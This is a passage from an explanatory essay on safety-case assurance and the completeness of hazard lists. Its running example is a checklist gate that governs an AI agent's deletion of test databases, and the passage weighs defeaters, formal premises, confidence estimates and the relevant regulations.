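Somebody then has to investigate the defeater. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes three outcomes. If the defeater is right, the engineers change the system or the argument. If it is wrong, they record why, so the next reviewer with the same worry finds an answer. They can also accept the defeater as a residual doubt if they can show that the risk is small.

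A long list of dismissed defeaters can be misleading, because some are easy to dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls these "confidence-inflating" and recommends recording the reasons and assumptions behind each dismissal, so that reviewers can reopen it if circumstances change. To help people find serious ones, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters from published safety cases. (This is one more finite list, and its developers have not yet tested it with users.)

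### From "all identified hazards" to "safe"

Engineers commonly build a safety case by listing the hazards, showing that each is under control, and concluding that the system is safe. In their slides *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, Cassano and Maibaum reduce this argument to two lines (all identified hazards have been mitigated, therefore the system is safe) and ask when such an argument is properly formulated. The argument also needs the premise that all hazards have been identified.

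Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses an insulin pump to show how engineers can support that premise. The pump's hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Hawkins acknowledges that the log may be incomplete and responds with two arguments. The first is that qualified people followed a clear and rigorous process and others reviewed the result. The second is that the pump's users know how to report new hazards and have the tools to do so.

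In the same example, experience with earlier pumps reveals a fourth hazard, an allergic reaction to the materials. Hawkins adds it to the log and extends the argument. But the argument about process could have been the same before anyone remembered the allergic reactions. It shows how carefully people looked for hazards, which is only indirect evidence of what they missed. Reports from users are more direct evidence, but they may come only after someone has had a reaction.

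A safety case can also miss hazards because its writers aren't really looking for them. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, found that its safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". Hawkins links such failures to a criticism Leveson has also made, that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is.

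### Several analyses in one argument

Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, build the argument from analyses designed to find hazards, which helps counter this bias. Their pattern combines FMEA, which looks for single failures with dangerous effects, with fault trees and STPA, which start from dangerous events in the whole system. For each hazard, the argument follows the reasoning of the method that found it, either from the event to its causes or from the causes to the event. It then links each cause to a countermeasure, with evidence that engineers specified, built and verified the countermeasure.

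In Gleirscher and Carlan's example, a train might depart with its doors open. The fault tree traces this to a combination of faulty position and infrared sensors, and the countermeasure is a more robust set of sensors. FMEA starts from a controller that calculates the wrong door position, and its countermeasures are the same sensors plus a fault detector for the controller. A reviewer can trace every countermeasure back to the danger that made it necessary. Gleirscher and Carlan tried an early version of their approach with 18 master's students in six groups, and four groups could use it directly.

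The pattern organises the hazards that the analyses found. Gleirscher and Carlan leave the question of whether to trust those analyses for later work. For simplicity, they also leave out common-cause failures, in which one event disables several things at once, though they note that variants of FMEA and fault trees can cover them. A company could therefore follow the basic pattern and still lose a database and its backup together because both were on the same volume.

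### No credible defeater left

Engineers also need to know when they can stop looking. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) borrows a stopping rule from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. Suppose Alice correctly believes it is two o'clock because a clock reads two, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She has a reason for her belief, but she is right only by luck. A gate can also be right by luck. If finance happened to abandon its month-end report last week, deleting `orders-test` does no harm, and the log records a success for a checklist that didn't cover the report.

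Rushby requires a belief to be indefeasible, meaning that no new information would make us give it up. Since nobody can be certain of that, Rushby settles for a belief when "we cannot imagine" any such information. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) conclude in *Assurance 2.0* that an argument over a list of hazards must include an explicit claim that the list is complete, with evidence for it. Until the engineers have that evidence, they can insert a claim that "something" is missing, as a reminder that the step is unfinished.

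Rushby accepts that hazards, unlike the parts of a machine, have no definitive list, so nobody can be sure of having thought of them all. Rushby proposes moving this doubt from the argument's logic to its evidence, where reviewers can judge which method the analysts used, how diligently they used it and how well it has worked in the past. Rushby says this "is not a trick", since it makes explicit a doubt that could otherwise have stayed hidden. That is an improvement, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger. HAZOP's record at finding the causes of real incidents, for example, isn't reassuring.

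Philosophers of science have a version of the same problem. A metal bar expands in proportion to its temperature, unless something rigid encases it or somebody is hammering one end flat, and the list of exceptions has no end. This is very close to McCarthy's qualification problem. As with hazards, Rushby's answer is to state the assumptions and provide evidence that they are sufficient.

Critics might also worry that investigating every doubt takes too much work, and that reviewers will keep inventing new ones. Rushby expects this to become easier as a case matures, because the record will already contain the reasons for dismissing most far-fetched objections. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, questions whether making such arguments more formal is worthwhile, partly because it may limit who can read them. This matters for the company because the person most likely to object to deleting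 `orders-test` works in finance and probably doesn't read logical notation.

The rule's main weakness is the phrase "cannot imagine", because engineers who have never heard of the month-end report can search sincerely, find nothing and meet the standard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends challengers who come from outside the developer and have the explicit goal of finding flaws. For a gate, colleagues from finance and legal would probably find more than outside engineers.

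### A case for the deletion checklist

A claim that the company could defend has to be much narrower than "the checklist is complete". It might read:

*When the gate approves the deletion of a database labelled "test" in the main cloud account, through the agent's one deletion function and with no outage or migration under way, the deletion does not destroy data that somebody still needs, break a program that still uses the database, or destroy records under a court order.*

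The company must enforce every limit in this claim. If the agent could also delete databases from a command line, a proof about the deletion function would say little about what the agent might do. The gate keeps Q1 to Q5, with Q4 now requiring a backup stored separately from the database, and adds four questions:

- Q6: Have 90 days passed without any program except the backup job reading from the database?
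- Q7: Is the job scheduler free of jobs that use it?
- Q8: Is it absent from the legal department's register of court orders?
- Q9: Is the account free of open incidents and migrations?

The proof that nine yeses rule out the three losses needs six premises:

1. The answers are correct and still hold when the deletion runs.
2. The deletion removes the named database and nothing else.
3. The company can restore the backup.
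4. Nobody needs data that arrived after the backup.
5. Any program that still uses the database has read from it in the past 90 days or has a job in the scheduler.
6. The register lists every database that a court order covers.

Premises 1 to 4, with Q4, rule out the loss of data. Premise 5, with Q6 and Q7, rules out the loss of programs, and premise 6, with Q8, rules out the loss of records. The proof does not use Q5, because a person's approval does not make any of the three losses impossible.

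Hafver and colleagues have a useful test for premises like these. Engineers may assume something only if they can enforce it, detect when it fails and respond, or reasonably require somebody else to control it. The company can enforce premise 4 by blocking changes to the database before it makes the backup. It can monitor premises 2 and 3 by deleting a dummy database every week and restoring it from backup. The legal department can take responsibility for premise 6, and a fresh check just before the deletion supports premise 1.

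Premise 5 is the weak one. Suppose a reviewer from finance points out that the auditors' report runs once a year. This defeater is correct, so the company changes 90 days to 400. An engineer then notices that the traffic log goes back only 180 days. This is also correct, so the gate has to escalate every deletion until the log covers 400 days. Somebody else objects that analysts copy figures into spreadsheets by hand. This defeater fails because analysts have to connect to the database to copy the figures, and the log records every connection. All three defeaters and the responses to them stay in the case.

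The whole case has six parts, and a different kind of defeater would overturn each:

| Part | What it supports | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage proof | Every set of answers, including "unknown", leads to one decision | A possible answer missing from the model |
| Domain-completeness proof | Nine yeses and the six premises rule out the three losses | A false premise, such as one that overlooks a yearly report |
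| Two independent hazard analyses | The losses and premises are the right ones | A hazard that both teams missed, or a shared diagram that misled both |
| Estimate of what remains | Unlisted concerns are rare | Reviewers who couldn't recognise such a concern, or a change in the agent's work |
| Runtime monitoring | The premises still hold | A premise that fails without setting off an alarm |
| Withdrawal triggers | The company stops relying on the claim when its basis changes | A change that no trigger covers |

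For the two analyses, the database engineers could hold a HAZOP while finance and legal staff do an STPA study, without sharing notes. The triggers might include a new tool, a new model, a change of storage provider, a failed restore and any loss that none of the nine questions would have caught. After any of these, the gate would escalate all deletions until somebody had reviewed the case.

If a comparison of the two teams' lists suggests that four questions are missing, that estimate is a defeater of the claim that the checklist is complete. The company could keep searching for missing questions, or it could weaken the claim to "fewer than one approved deletion in 1,000 causes one of these losses". By the rule of three, 3,000 independent deletions without a loss would support the weaker claim with 95% confidence, provided that the company would notice a loss. Barrett and colleagues describe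 the same trade-off between the strength of a claim and the confidence it deserves.

Some doubts will remain, such as whether a recovery script that runs only after a disaster uses a database. Bloomfield and Rushby let engineers accept a doubt if its likelihood and worst consequences together fall below a threshold, and they warn that ten minor doubts may be acceptable where a hundred are not. Engineers can't work out the worst consequences of a doubt that nobody has thought of, but the company can limit those consequences by disconnecting the database for some weeks before deleting it.

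### How much confidence the case deserves

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Let C be the claim that the list has no gap and E a piece of evidence. One measure of the weight of E is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

Suppose a month without a reported loss is 99% likely if the list has no gap and 95% likely if it has one, because gaps rarely matter and people seldom trace a loss to its cause. Someone who began at 50% confidence should move only to 51%. Now suppose that a fresh team searches for a week without finding a new question, and that this is 70% likely if there is no gap and 10% likely if there is. The same person should move to about 88%. (These numbers are invented, but they show why a search by new people can be worth more than another quiet month.)

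Combining such judgments over a whole case is harder. Barrett and colleagues tried it on part of a safety case for an advanced AI model. That part argued that the model lacked the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks, and it had seven components, all of which had to be true. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the whole would be only about 70%. To reach 95% for the whole, each component needed about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. They expected confidence that high to be very hard to reach wherever it depends on judgments about the future.

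The method they used came from Bloomfield and Rushby, who no longer recommend it for general use. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains that the calculated confidence always falls towards the top of the argument, almost regardless of what the argument is. If the company had 80% confidence in each of its two hazard analyses, multiplying would give 64%, even though two different searches for the same gaps should normally raise confidence. The newer method therefore treats parts that reinforce each other differently from parts that must all hold. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that conditions such as completeness are often the main source of remaining doubt.

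Hafver and colleagues mark each claim as true, false or uncertain rather than giving it a number. If a necessary premise is uncertain, so is the conclusion. Under this method, the company's completeness claim would be uncertain until somebody finds a way to enforce or monitor premise 5. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

Even imperfect confidence in completeness is valuable, as a formula in Rushby's paper shows. If p is the probability that the list has no gap, and a gap would cause harm in a fraction f of deletions, the chance of n independent deletions without harm is

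p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and f = 1/1,000, the chance of 2,000 deletions without a failure is about 91%, and it never falls below 90% however many deletions follow. If the gate certainly had a gap, the chance would be about 14% and would keep falling. But a company with ten such gates, each with p = 0.9, should expect one of them to have a gap.

### What laws and standards require

British law on offshore oil and gas comes close to demanding completeness. In its safety case, an operator must show that it has identified all hazards that could cause a major accident, as far as can reasonably be expected at the time of submission. According to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance on an earlier version of the rules, the regulator uses professional judgement to accept a case, and its acceptance doesn't prove safety.

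The EU's AI Act imposes a narrower duty. Providers of high-risk AI systems must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take account of what they learn after release. An agent that tidies up test databases would probably not count as high-risk. If the company applied the same test anyway, it could hardly excuse the missing question by saying that nobody knew about the month-end report, because it is easy to foresee that some forgotten program might still use an old database.

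Two vehicle standards deal more directly with unforeseen situations. ISO 21448, which covers dangers that arise in road vehicles without any fault, divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Developers have to reduce the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level, which implies that they aren't expected to list every scenario. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case and provides long lists of prompts for the people writing it. It also requires them to learn from surprises in operation. Neither standard requires a complete list, nor does the AI Act.

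For agents, the World Economic Forum proposes a written authorization for each deployment. It records the agent's scope, operating context, authority and controls, the evidence required, the accountable owners and how often they must renew the authorization. The company could use this record to set the limits of its claim and name the person who withdraws it. The Forum also warns that many agents in an organisation may share one model, so a single weakness can affect them all. So if a model answers any of a gate's questions, a defeater found at that gate is a reason to review every other gate that uses the same model.
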